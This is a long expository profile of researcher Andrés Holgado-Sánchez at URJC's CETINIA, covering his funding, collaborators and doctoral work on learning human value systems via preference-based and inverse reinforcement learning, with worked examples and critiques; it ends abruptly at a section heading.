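# Andrés Holgado-Sánchez: career and doctoral research on value learning at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos

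## Who is Andrés Holgado-Sánchez, and where is the doctoral research done?

Andrés Holgado-Sánchez is a predoctoral researcher at CETINIA, the Centre for Intelligent Information Technologies of Universidad Rey Juan Carlos (URJC) in Madrid. Holgado-Sánchez studies value learning, in which software infers from people's choices and comparisons what a value such as safety means in a particular setting and how much each person cares about it. The first papers appeared in 2023, and most of the papers were written with Sascha Ossowski and Holger Billhardt, who are also at the centre.

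The work is part of value alignment, the attempt to make the decisions of AI systems respect ethical principles and human values. A common approach is to have a system imitate people, or to train it on their feedback, until it behaves as they would like. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can then explain the learned behaviour in terms of the values behind it. They want to represent values explicitly, as functions that a program can compute and a person can inspect, and to learn those functions from examples, because experts find them hard to write by hand.

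### Post and education

URJC pays for the post through its C1 PREDOC 2025 call, which funds predoctoral contracts for trainee researchers in its departments, according to the acknowledgements of the 2026 journal article. That article and a 2026 conference paper with two Australian researchers both give CETINIA as Holgado-Sánchez's affiliation, and neither mentions a thesis defence or a later post.

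The contract cannot have covered all of the research. Consorcio Madroño's *Holgado Sánchez, Andrés*, a profile on a research portal for Madrid's universities, lists four papers from 2023 and 2024, all from before the call. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) thank a URJC project called AGROBOTS and do not mention the predoctoral contract. Neither the papers nor the profile says when the doctorate began or mentions any post held before the contract.

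Little information is available about Holgado-Sánchez's education. A self-written GitHub profile under the name Andrés Holgado Sánchez describes a graduate of Universidad Autónoma de Madrid with a double degree in computer science and mathematics who wants to learn about AI and robotics. It doesn't give a graduation year or mention a master's degree.

The thesis supervisors are also undocumented. Ossowski and Billhardt may be the supervisors, since they co-authored most of the papers, but the leading members of a small research group would be expected to do that even if they weren't supervising the thesis.

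### CETINIA and Agreement Technologies

URJC's Artificial Intelligence research group works within CETINIA and belongs to the Department of Informatics and Statistics (University Rey Juan Carlos, *Artificial Intelligence Research Group*, 2020). According to its URJC home page, the group's main objective is explainable and trustworthy AI, especially in large open distributed systems. These are networks in which programs from different makers, working for different owners, have to deal with one another.

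Ossowski directs the centre. The staff page at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos lists a degree in informatics from Oldenburg (1993), a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the Technical University of Madrid (1997) and more than 200 research papers, with applications in health care, transport management and electricity grids. The core of the group has worked together since at least 2007. Consorcio Madroño's *Ossowski, Dirk Sascha* includes papers from that year with Billhardt, on trust in virtual organisations, and with Alberto Fernández, on coordinating web services.

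Those topics fit into a research programme called Agreement Technologies, which develops methods for autonomous programs, each acting for a person or a firm, to reach agreements that everyone involved can accept. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings first used the term in the early 2000s. Carles Sierra developed the idea in a Spanish national project, and Ossowski then chaired a research network of about 200 researchers from 25 European countries.

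The programme arranged its methods in a stack. Suppose that a shop's program and a haulier's program are negotiating a delivery.

- Semantic methods make sure that both programs mean the same thing by, say, "delivery by Friday".
- Norms fix which agreements are valid at all.
- Organisational structures, such as roles, narrow the options further.
- Argumentation and negotiation pick one agreement from those that remain.
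- Trust and reputation methods track whether the parties keep to what they agreed.

Even if the two programs interpret each other's messages correctly, follow every norm and carry out what they agreed, they can still reach a bad agreement, such as a schedule that sends lorries past a school at nine in the morning. Norms are meant to prevent such outcomes, but somebody has to choose them, and choosing well requires some measure of how far each norm serves each value. Other researchers have built methods for this, which select the set of norms that best fits an ordered list of values.

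Human values entered the programme at roughly this point. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that software agents should use their autonomy responsibly, and that Agreement Technologies will matter here only if researchers find ways to keep agreements in line with moral values. They favour "value-aware" agents, programs that represent human values explicitly and can reason about them. *Autonomía basada en valores* (Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues, 2026), a chapter for Spanish readers that Holgado-Sánchez co-wrote, reviews techniques for governing systems of many agents and then presents recent models of value-aware agents. It appeared in Funcas' *Ingeniería de la IA responsable*, a collection on the engineering of responsible AI.

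### Grants and projects

Four grants recur in the acknowledgements, besides the predoctoral contract.

| Grant | Reference | Source of the money | Where the acknowledgement appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | TED2021-131295B-C33 | Spanish science ministry and state research agency, with EU recovery funds | 2025 symposium paper; 2026 journal article and book chapter |
| COSASS | PID2021-123673OB-C32 | The same ministry and agency, with EU regional development funds in some acknowledgements | 2025 symposium paper; 2026 journal article and book chapter |
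| EVASAI | PID2024-158227NB-C32 | The ministry and agency, with EU regional development funds | 2026 journal article and book chapter |
| AGROBOTS | None given | Community of Madrid, through URJC | 2025 symposium paper |

An acknowledgement shows that a grant supported a paper, but not what Holgado-Sánchez did in the project or whether the grant paid a salary.

A later version of the Consorcio Madroño profile lists Holgado-Sánchez as a researcher on one project, *Ingeniería de valores en IA social-Aprendizaje de Valores en IA Social* (roughly, "value engineering in social AI, value learning in social AI"), which runs from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2027. Joaquín Arias and Billhardt lead it, and the other researchers include Ossowski, Mar Moreno-Rebato and Marcelo Karanik. The 2026 journal article discusses Karanik's model of value systems.

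This project is probably EVASAI. The acronym matches an English title like "Engineering Values in Social AI", and EVASAI's reference number dates from 2024, which fits a 2025 start. However, the portal doesn't list an acronym or reference number that would confirm the match.

### Collaborators

Fernández, who is also at CETINIA, co-wrote a 2024 paper on an ontology of values and the 2026 journal article. Arias and Moreno-Rebato co-wrote the early work on value-aware decisions. Arias also co-wrote a 2025 paper on route choice, as did Javier Bajo. Sara Degli-Esposti, of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), co-wrote *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which moved the research from single agents to groups.

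The most distant collaborators are Peter Vamplew, Professor of Information Technology at Federation University in Ballarat (Federation University, *Vamplew, Peter (Prof)*), and Richard Dazeley of Deakin University in Geelong. Holgado-Sánchez worked with both on *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), which extends the work on societies to step-by-step decisions.

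In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward. The multi-objective kind suits research on values because it keeps several scores separate instead of merging them at the start, so a researcher can assign one to each value. Vamplew had already applied this approach to safety. Federation University's *improving the safety of advanced ai systems* (2024) reports that Vamplew and Cameron Foale won funding for such work from the charitable initiative Founders Pledge, in collaboration with a research collective spanning Federation, Deakin and the University of New South Wales.

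There is no record of whether the joint paper came out of a research stay in Australia. The paper lists CETINIA as Holgado-Sánchez's only affiliation and mentions no visit.

### Values, groundings and value systems

The papers share a few terms that can be explained with the example of a commute. Two drivers, Ana and Luis, can each take the motorway or a slower back road to work, and the values that matter to them are efficiency and ecology.

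A **value** is an abstract concept that guides behaviour and whose interpretation depends on context. It starts as only a label, such as "ecology", which a program can't use until somebody supplies an alignment function that gives every option a number for how far it promotes the value. In their route-choice example, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest basing the function for ecology on a route's expected carbon dioxide emissions, which a program can estimate from the route's length and average speed. The alignment functions for all the values together form the **grounding**, which defines what those values mean in a given setting.

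A **value system** is an agent's ranking of the options according to the importance it gives to each value. The papers express it through non-negative weights that sum to 1. An option's score is the sum of its alignments with each value, each multiplied by that value's weight.

Suppose the motorway scores 0.9 on efficiency and 0.3 on ecology, and the back road scores 0.5 and 0.8. Ana gives efficiency a weight of 0.7 and ecology 0.3. The motorway comes to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 and the back road to 0.59, so Ana takes the motorway. Luis has weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The motorway comes to 0.42 and the back road to 0.74, so Luis takes the back road. The two drivers agree on what efficiency and ecology mean and choose differently only because they weight them differently.

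This way of modelling people has limitations. No weight can be negative, so the model can't represent someone who opposes a value. Because the scores are added together, a large enough gain on one value makes up for a loss on any other that carries less than the full weight, so the model poorly describes someone who would never compromise on safety. It also rates options only by how much good they produce, with each value as a separate source of good. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge research in moral psychology according to which people judge mostly by fast intuition, without such calculation. They accept some simplification in order to represent values in a form that a computer can work with.

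**Value learning** here means inferring the alignment functions from human examples instead of writing them by hand. The methods in the papers usually learn the weights as well.

### Decisions in steps, and two ways to learn from people

A drive is a chain of decisions, one at each junction. The standard model for this is the **Markov decision process** (MDP). It consists of states (where the car is), actions (which way to turn), the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a **reward**, a number attached to each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete journey. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

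Values enter through the reward. Instead of a single number, each step gets a list of numbers, one per value. The sum of the ecology rewards along a journey is that journey's alignment with ecology. An agent's own reward for a step is the weighted sum of the list:

R_agent(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_mR_m(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, m is the number of values, and w₁ to w_m are the agent's value system weights. A program given the rewards and weights can search for the policy that best suits this agent, but at the start both are unknown.

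One source of evidence is behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from journeys Ana actually made, assumes that Ana was pursuing some unknown reward as well as possible, and looks for a reward whose best policy reproduces those journeys. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. With the numbers above, the motorway is Ana's best route for any weight on efficiency greater than about 0.56, so even a year of motorway commutes cannot distinguish a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues also worry that rewards learned this way may only distinguish the best behaviour from the rest, and so fail to rank the mediocre options.

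The alternative is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare two trajectories at a time and the program fits a reward that agrees with their answers, then usually learns a policy that maximises it. The pairs can include journeys that nobody would choose to make, so the program also learns about poor options. Researchers can also ask one question to learn about the grounding ("Which of these journeys is greener?") and another to learn about the weights ("Which would you rather take?"), whereas recorded behaviour mixes the two together. The drawback is that somebody has to answer every question, while a log of past journeys may already exist. The 2026 journal article draws on both kinds of learning.

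## What did the first papers do, and why did they turn to learning values?

In the first papers, a person writes the alignment function by hand, so no values are learned. The research question is what a program should do with that function. The first two papers are both about distributing water during a drought, and both use equity as the value.

### Plans that a program should refuse

A program can judge a plan by scoring each state along the way on a value, such as equity, and averaging the scores. Suppose two plans for sharing water among villages take four steps each. The first scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 for equity, an average of 0.725. The second scores 0.7 at every step. The first plan has the higher average, although some people have almost no water at its third step.

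In *On admissible behaviours for goal-oriented decision-making of value-aware agents* (2023), Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues proposed excluding such plans before comparing the rest. A **value-admissible behaviour** is a criterion that a plan must meet to be acceptable with respect to a value, however good the plan's average is. A program whose goal is to deliver a fixed amount of water, for example, may then use only plans that meet the criterion, even if a quicker plan exists.

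Spanish law requires water to be distributed equitably at all times during a drought. This matches the "local" behaviour, in which the program must at every step take an action that leads to the most equitable state within reach. In the 2023 setting, the plans that followed this rule were also the plans with the highest equity overall, provided that the measure of equity satisfied the Pigou-Dalton principle, by which moving water from a better-supplied person to a worse-supplied one raises equity. But the paper offered no efficient algorithm for finding admissible plans, and the result about equity does not carry over to more complicated settings.

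### Relaxing the rule

Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024) tried the local rule in such a setting. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* appeared in *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Osman and Steels, 2024), the proceedings of a 2023 workshop in Kraków. The research portal of Consorcio Madroño wrongly lists the paper under a 2013 conference on AI in medicine.

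A simulated 60,000-litre tanker truck carries water from one reservoir to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. Each move takes about an hour, during which the villages use up water, much faster once they are well supplied. Equity is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, calculated over the water available to each of the 2,335 people, so a score of 1 means that everyone has the same amount.

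Under the local rule, the truck never visits the smallest village, which has 25 inhabitants. Even the smallest delivery, 15,000 litres, would give them 600 litres each and immediately make the distribution less equal. Most of the surplus would disappear within about three hours, because the village uses 100 litres per person per hour whenever it has more than 350 per person. But the local rule is based only on the next state, so this later improvement doesn't affect where the truck goes.

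The relaxed version, ε-local behaviour, permits any action whose next state scores within a margin ε of the best reachable state. If the best reachable state scores 0.85 and ε is 0.1, the truck may move to any state that scores at least 0.75. This helps when a slightly worse step now can lead to better states later. A second criterion requires every state to score at least τ, which was 0.7 in the experiments.

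Searching through all possible delivery plans is rarely feasible, so the program learns a policy by trial and error. The first algorithm, ε-ADQL, keeps tables that estimate how good each action is in the long run in each state, with water levels grouped into a few bands to keep the tables small. It repeats four steps:

1. Find the permitted actions and take the one with the highest estimate. Some of the time (30% at first, falling to zero), take a random action instead, permitted or not.
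2. Record the equity r of the new state.
3. Compute the error δ = r − r̄ + Q₂(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a). Here r̄ is the estimated average equity, Q₁(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and Q₂(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best permitted action in the new state.
4. Adjust the old estimate and r̄ slightly in the direction of δ.

Q₁ and Q₂ are two tables that swap roles at random, which reduces a bias a single table would have. Subtracting r̄ directs the learning towards high average equity over a process with no natural end.

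The second algorithm, ε-CADQL, adds the floor by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward for each violation. It can't forbid states below 0.7, because the villages may start in such a state and be unable to leave it in one move. The penalty starts at zero and grows slowly towards a cap, which is the average equity divided by the share of steps that violate the floor. With an average equity of 0.8 and violations in 5% of steps, the cap is 16.

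Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that this guarantees a preference for paths without violations, which seems too strong. With a penalty of 16, a path that averages 0.90 and violates the floor in 1% of steps scores 0.74 after the penalty, which beats a path with no violations and an average of 0.72. The cap rises as violations become rarer, so the problem should shrink during training, but a path with rare violations can still score higher than one with none.

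In a test from one fixed starting point, average equity was 0.71 under the local rule, 0.842 under ε-ADQL and 0.812 under ε-CADQL. Only ε-CADQL stayed above the floor throughout. The researchers then ran the policies from 1,000 random starting points and added a policy trained without a margin but tested with one. They also tightened the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 without retraining.

| Policy | Average equity, ε = 0.1 | Steps below the floor, ε = 0.1 | Average equity, ε = 0.01 | Steps below the floor, ε = 0.01 |
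|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with no margin | 0.86 | 3.65% | below 0.81 | at least 18% |
| ε-ADQL | about 0.82 | about 5.6% | below 0.81 | at least 18% |
| ε-CADQL | about 0.82 | about 5.6% | 0.84 | 3.56% |

All three did better than the local rule in the medium and long run, which is good evidence for relaxing it, at least in this simulation. The evidence for the new algorithms is more mixed. At the margin used in training, the policy that had ignored the margin while learning did better on both measures. ε-CADQL was clearly better only after the margin was tightened. Its average equity even rose, which is odd because the looser margin already allowed every action that the tighter one allows, so its estimates must have been some way from optimal.

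The method also has to compute the permitted actions at every step, which takes time and becomes infeasible if the truck can deliver any amount instead of multiples of 15,000 litres. The experiments cover only one value, so they don't show what to do when equity conflicts with another value, such as efficiency.

### A shared vocabulary

Another early project dealt with terminology. Researchers who build value-aware agents use words such as "norm" and "alignment" in different senses. Some judge a norm by the situations it leads to, while others hold that a norm in itself promotes or demotes a value.

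In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a subject (its classes), the relations that can hold between them, and rules that let software check a description for contradictions and draw conclusions from it. In 2024, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues published one for research on value-aware agents in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*. Its main classes are agents, norms, values, outcomes and statements. Norms affect agents, and agents take part in outcomes. Agents also make statements about how well a norm or outcome fits a value in a particular context, based on some property of that norm or outcome. The ontology therefore treats alignment with a value as an agent's claim, so two agents can disagree about it without making the description contradictory.

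One of the theories they encoded, by Nardine Osman and Mark d'Inverno, represents a value as a tree. General concepts are at the top and measurable properties at the bottom. Fairness, for instance, can mean an equal distribution of workload in one context and balanced give and take in another. Suppose that a manager has the first meaning in mind when drawing up a rota:

- "Fairness" and "equal workload" are *concept nodes*, and a relation records that the first generalises the second.
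- Below them is a *property node* for something measurable, such as the gap in hours between the busiest and the least busy worker.
- Each node has an importance, and the property has a degree of satisfaction in each state of the world.
- The whole tree is a *statement* by the manager, tied to the context of the rota.

They also encoded a theory by Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra, who judge norms by their consequences, and one by Marc Serramia and colleagues, who do not. The project's page, *VAE Ontology*, describes all three implementations as partial. The theories needed 8, 14 and 27 notions respectively, and the number of logical axioms per notion fell from 100 to about 52 and then 25. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count this as increasing conciseness, but the evidence is weak because, by their own account, most of the work on the first theory went into the technical details of its running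 example.

A more serious limitation is that the ontology language has limited support for arithmetic, so the ontology can record that an alignment function exists but often can't calculate its result. The language also treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so software can't conclude that a set of norms is free of conflicts just because nobody has recorded one. The researchers had yet to try the ontology in a working value-aware system.

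### The case for explicit values, and an objection

Billhardt, Fernández, Holgado-Sánchez and Ossowski make the general case for explicit values in their 2026 chapter for Funcas. They begin by arguing that the more sophisticated the tasks people delegate to software agents, the less they can supervise each decision, and that instructions rarely list every means an agent must not use. Billhardt and colleagues compare this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

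Their longest example is a system of road junctions at which self-driving cars bid for the right to cross. In simulations by Matteo Vasirani and Ossowski, drivers who paid more waited less. When each junction also adjusted its minimum price to demand, average travel times across the network were shorter than under first come, first served. A legal analysis found that the scheme would break Spanish law, because drivers must be able to use public roads for free. The designers could fix this by letting a car through without payment after a certain wait. But it would still sell priority on a public road, and neither the simulations nor the law can settle whether that is acceptable.

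Billhardt and colleagues prefer to give agents a formal value system to reason with as they run, rather than have designers try to settle such questions in advance, because this is more flexible and lets an agent explain its choices in terms that people understand. In their example, a traveller gives sustainability a weight of 0.5, safety 0.3 and efficiency 0.2. The bicycle is the most sustainable option, but the metro scores highest overall, with 8.4 points to the bicycle's 7.6 and the car's 5.7. The agent can explain that the metro beats the bicycle on safety and efficiency, which together outweigh the bicycle's advantage in sustainability. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman likewise makes explanation in terms of values one of the field's three pillars, along with representing values formally and ensuring that agents are aligned with them.

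The objection that people judge mostly by intuition, not by adding up values, draws on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In the 2026 journal article, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues largely concede it, though they note that people often reason at length when their emotions conflict. They reply that the model only has to reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation precisely enough, without copying the process. They present this as a hypothesis and plan to test it in real-world settings.

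I think this reply is reasonable, since an agent that chooses by a weighted sum can honestly explain its choice that way, however its user makes decisions. But the hypothesis could fail for some kinds of judgement. In the trolley problem, which the Funcas chapter also discusses, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Some people would refuse to divert it however many lives were at stake. Adding "not causing harm" as another weighted value would not capture that refusal, because weighted values can be traded off against each other.

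### From writing values down to learning them

An agent can reason correctly from a bad alignment function and still behave badly. The equity function in the water experiments is a good example. It uses the Gini index, which compares people's shares and ignores amounts, so equity is 1 if everybody has 5 litres, although the World Health Organization puts basic needs at 50 to 100 litres per person per day. The index also changes little when a small group goes without water. If the village of 25 people has none and everyone else has equal amounts, equity is still about 0.99. If the village of 260 has none either, equity is about 0.88, which is still above the floor of 0.7. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had introduced admissibility partly to rule out plans that leave people without enough water for basic needs, but this floor does not rule them out.

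In this case a designer could add a minimum amount per person. Other values are harder to write down. Billhardt and colleagues are wary of coding value systems by hand, even from surveys and interviews, because the meaning of a value varies between contexts and social groups, people often don't know which values drive their decisions, and the resulting numbers are hard to calibrate. The 2026 journal article also cites the risk of misspecification as a reason to learn values from examples.

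Learning was an early goal. A short paper by Holgado-Sánchez (2023), *Value-Awareness Engineering*, appeared in the same conference volume as the 2023 paper on admissibility. Its subtitle refers to a move towards learning context-based value taxonomies, which are trees like the one for fairness above.

*Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Holgado-Sánchez wrote with Arias, Bajo and others, applied value learning to route choice. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas the program in the water experiments started with a reward and searched for good behaviour.

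In the journal article's road example, average travel time and fuel consumption describe each stretch of road. To learn what sustainability means, the program needs journeys that serve it as well as possible. It also needs a particular driver's chosen journeys to learn how much that driver cares about sustainability.

People still have to name the values, supply suitable examples and decide which features of a road the reward may depend on. If the data describe only travel time and fuel, the program can't learn that some drivers avoid a street because there is a school on it.

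## How does the method infer one agent's values from comparisons and behaviour?

In their 2026 article in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split value learning into two tasks. The program first uses experts' comparisons to learn what each value means. It then uses a particular agent's behaviour to learn how much weight that agent gives each value. Researchers could instead get the meanings from questionnaires and still learn the weights from behaviour. Either way, the agents must roughly agree on what the values mean.

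### The formal model

The article's running example is a driver who can take a short, congested route through the city centre or a highway that takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. The scores are penalties, so they are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
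| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

In the article's notation, A_v(e) is the alignment of option e with value v, and the grounding G lists an option's alignments with all the values, so G(highway) = (−2.1, −1.2). A *value system function* combines these alignments into one number, f(A_v₁(e), …, A_vₘ(e)). The function represents the agent's value system if sorting the options by this number reproduces the agent's ranking, including any ties.

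The city route is 0.3 better on efficiency, and the highway is 0.8 better on sustainability. This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so f(x, y) = 2x + y and the highway scores higher. A model that compared the routes on efficiency first and used sustainability only to break ties would pick the city route. Under the weighted sum, the driver would choose the city route only if efficiency had more than 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.67 times the weight of sustainability, which is a weight above about 0.73 when the two weights sum to 1.

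Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that weights mean nothing without the units of the scores. If somebody converts the efficiency scores from hours to minutes, they become −108 and −126, and the same weights of 2 and 1 now favour the city route by a wide margin.

The method only has to find a value system function equivalent to the one behind an agent's choices, not the exact function. Two value system functions are equivalent if they rank the options identically.

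### Adding up steps and values

To apply this model to journeys with many steps, the researchers assume that a journey's alignment with a value is the sum of the rewards for its steps. The program then only has to learn a reward for each state and action. But the total can be high despite a terrible step. Of the two water plans in the earlier example, the one that leaves people almost without water at its third step has the higher total equity, 2.9 against 2.8. A reward function can compensate by giving such a step a very low score. Values that depend on history, such as taking turns fairly, are harder to represent unless the state records who has already had a turn.

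They also assume that an agent combines values with fixed, non-negative weights, which rules out some sensible preferences. Suppose three routes score (−1, −3), (−3, −1) and (−2.1, −2.1) on efficiency and sustainability. With equal weights, the first two routes each average −2 and the third averages −2.1. Any other weights raise the average of one of the first two. A driver might well prefer the third route because it is tolerable on both counts, but no weights rank it first.

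Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights can't express more complex preferences. A neural network could combine the values more flexibly, but they argue that it would seriously harm interpretability, and much of the reason for using explicit values is to see what matters to an agent.

### Learning what each value means

In principle, inverse reinforcement learning could learn what sustainability means from the journeys of a driver who cares only about sustainability, but those choices don't show how the rejected options compare with each other. If an agent always chooses action a over b and c, any reward function that ranks a highest fits the evidence, whether it rates b as better than c or far worse.

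The ranking of inferior options matters because an agent with several values often chooses an option that isn't the best on any one of them. The program also has to learn the size of the gaps between options, not just their order. If it correctly learned that the highway is more sustainable but put the gap at 0.4 instead of 0.8, it would wrongly predict that the driver with weights of 2 and 1 takes the city route, since 2 × 0.3 is more than 0.4.

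The method therefore uses comparisons that state how much better one trajectory is than another. For two trajectories τ and τ′, the Bradley-Terry model turns their alignments with a value v into a number between 0 and 1:

y = exp(A_v(τ)) / [exp(A_v(τ)) + exp(A_v(τ′))]

If τ is the highway and τ′ the city route, the gap in sustainability is 0.8 and y is about 0.69. If the two routes were equally sustainable, y would be 0.5. Here y is an exact measure of the degree of preference, although researchers usually interpret it as the probability that a person prefers τ.

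A neural network predicts the reward for each step from features such as the length or type of a road. The program adds up these rewards along each trajectory and puts the totals into the same formula, which gives a predicted preference p. It then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the comparisons:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For y = 0.69, the loss is 0.693 if the network rates both routes equally (p = 0.5) and reaches its minimum of 0.619 when p is also 0.69. If the network exaggerates the difference and predicts 0.9, the loss rises to 0.79. If the comparison recorded only that the highway is greener, y would be 1, and the loss would keep falling as the network widened the gap between its ratings of the two routes. The program repeats the process with a separate reward function for each value.

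Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three results about this procedure.

- **Proposition 1** concerns the trajectories in the training data. If the network is able to represent the true reward, training reaches the minimum loss, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, then the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant.
- **Proposition 2** concerns combinations of values. If the learned scores equal the true ones up to a constant for each value and one positive scaling factor that all the values share, then every set of linear weights ranks the trajectories exactly as it would with the true scores.
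- **Proposition 3** covers trajectories outside the data. If the true and learned rewards are both linear in p features, comparisons among p + 1 suitable trajectories determine the reward exactly. The trajectories are suitable if the table of their feature totals, with an added column of ones, has rank p + 1, which means that no row is redundant.

With three features, as in the road simulation below, four well-chosen journeys could be enough. But nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which journeys to choose, so the researchers expect to need many more. Proposition 1 alone guarantees nothing about journeys that aren't in the data.

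The exact value of y is the harder requirement to meet. No expert can look at two routes and report 0.69 rather than 0.75. Long trajectories make this worse, because a gap of 10 already gives a y of 0.99995 and a gap of 20 gives one even closer to 1, a difference that a simulation can record but a person can't.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, but don't test, having people rate each trajectory on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and putting the ratings into the formula in place of the alignments. Ratings of 4 and 2 would give a y of 0.88. But people may use the scale differently for different values, for example by spreading out their ratings for comfort and bunching those for sustainability. The values would then lack the shared scaling factor that Proposition 2 requires. The program might still predict choices well by learning different weights to compensate, but those weights would partly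 reflect how people use rating scales.

### Learning how much each value counts

Once the program has a reward function for each value, it only needs a few weights to describe an agent. It looks for them with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a procedure that has five steps here:

1. Count how often the agent takes each action in each state.
2. Start with arbitrary weights and use them to combine the value rewards into one reward.
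3. Compute a policy for this reward in which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance.
4. Compute how often that policy would take each action in each state.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of counts, and repeat from the third step with the new combined reward.

Because the combined reward is a weighted sum, the weight of a value goes up if the agent's journeys serve that value better than the policy's journeys do, and down if they serve it worse. If the agent averages −1.2 on sustainability and the policy averages −1.6, the weight on sustainability rises in proportion to the gap of 0.4. The weights stop changing when the policy achieves as much of each value as the agent does.

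The method also assumes that values are the agent's main reason for choosing and that anything else only breaks ties. If a driver detours down a particular street every morning to drop off a child, the method has to attribute the detour to the listed values, such as efficiency or sustainability.

### The two simulations

The first simulation, Firefighters, is about a fire in a high-rise building. A state consists of the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's health, which gives 400 combinations. The firefighter can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information. (The accepted manuscript mentions 1,200 states and seven actions, which doesn't match its own list of features. The published article has 400 and five.)

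The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible no matter what. Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 on both values. Otherwise, as long as somebody is still inside, evacuating people scores 1 for proximity, but its score for professionalism falls as the fire gets more intense. The researchers say evacuation should also be less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but their formula instead deducts 0.1 when the firefighter knows it well. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, which tests whether the program can recover whatever function the researchers wrote, but it shows how easy it is to make a mistake when writing an alignment function by hand.

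The second simulation, Roadworld, uses a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai. The values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and each has a cost per segment that depends on road type and length.

The researchers generated trajectories for the training comparisons by taking a random action 80% of the time and otherwise the best action for the value in question, so the data include many poor trajectories. They repeated each experiment ten times. To test the learned functions, they took 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked how often the learned and true functions ranked each pair the same way, treating very small differences as ties.

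| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Different trajectories in them | 9,000 | 2,500 |
| Sets of weights tested | 6 | 10 |
| Agreement with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Agreement with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The perfect score for learned meanings in Roadworld is weak evidence because the task is easy. The network receives a segment's fuel, comfort and time costs, and each value's true reward is one of these three inputs, so the network only has to learn which one to copy. Firefighters is a better test because its rewards follow rules that depend on the situation. Even there, the network's design makes the task somewhat easier by restricting outputs to between −1 and 1, the range of the true rewards.

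The program recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002. The learned policies also behaved like the originals. As the weight on professionalism went from 0 to 1, the average professionalism of the original policies' trajectories rose from 4.25 to 4.91, and that of the learned policies rose from 4.24 to 4.91.

### When different weights produce the same routes

In Roadworld, the program reproduced every simulated driver's routes, apart from ties between equally good ones, but it often got the weights wrong.

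| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, but the program gives sustainability a weight of about 0.15, mostly by giving efficiency too little. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between the two values. A primary road takes less fuel and less time per metre than a residential street, and a longer route takes more of both. A driver who wants to save time therefore tends to save fuel as well, and the routes don't show which one the driver wanted.

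The way the simulated drivers choose probably contributes too. They always take the best route, so their behaviour is the same across a range of weights, as with Ana's commute. The simulated firefighters choose partly at random, with better actions more likely, so how often they choose a worse action indicates how much worse it is. This gives the program more information about the weights, which may be why it did so well there.

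The wrong weights are harmless if the aim is only to predict routes on the same map, but they are a problem for explaining choices. A navigation program using them would tell the first driver that sustainability accounted for about 15% of the weight behind a choice, when the true figure is zero. They could also lead to bad predictions if the correlation weakened, for instance because a new road was fast but used a lot of fuel. The random pairs already contain some unusual journeys, and the learned function gets one pair in 20 wrong for this driver.

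### How far this is from real drivers

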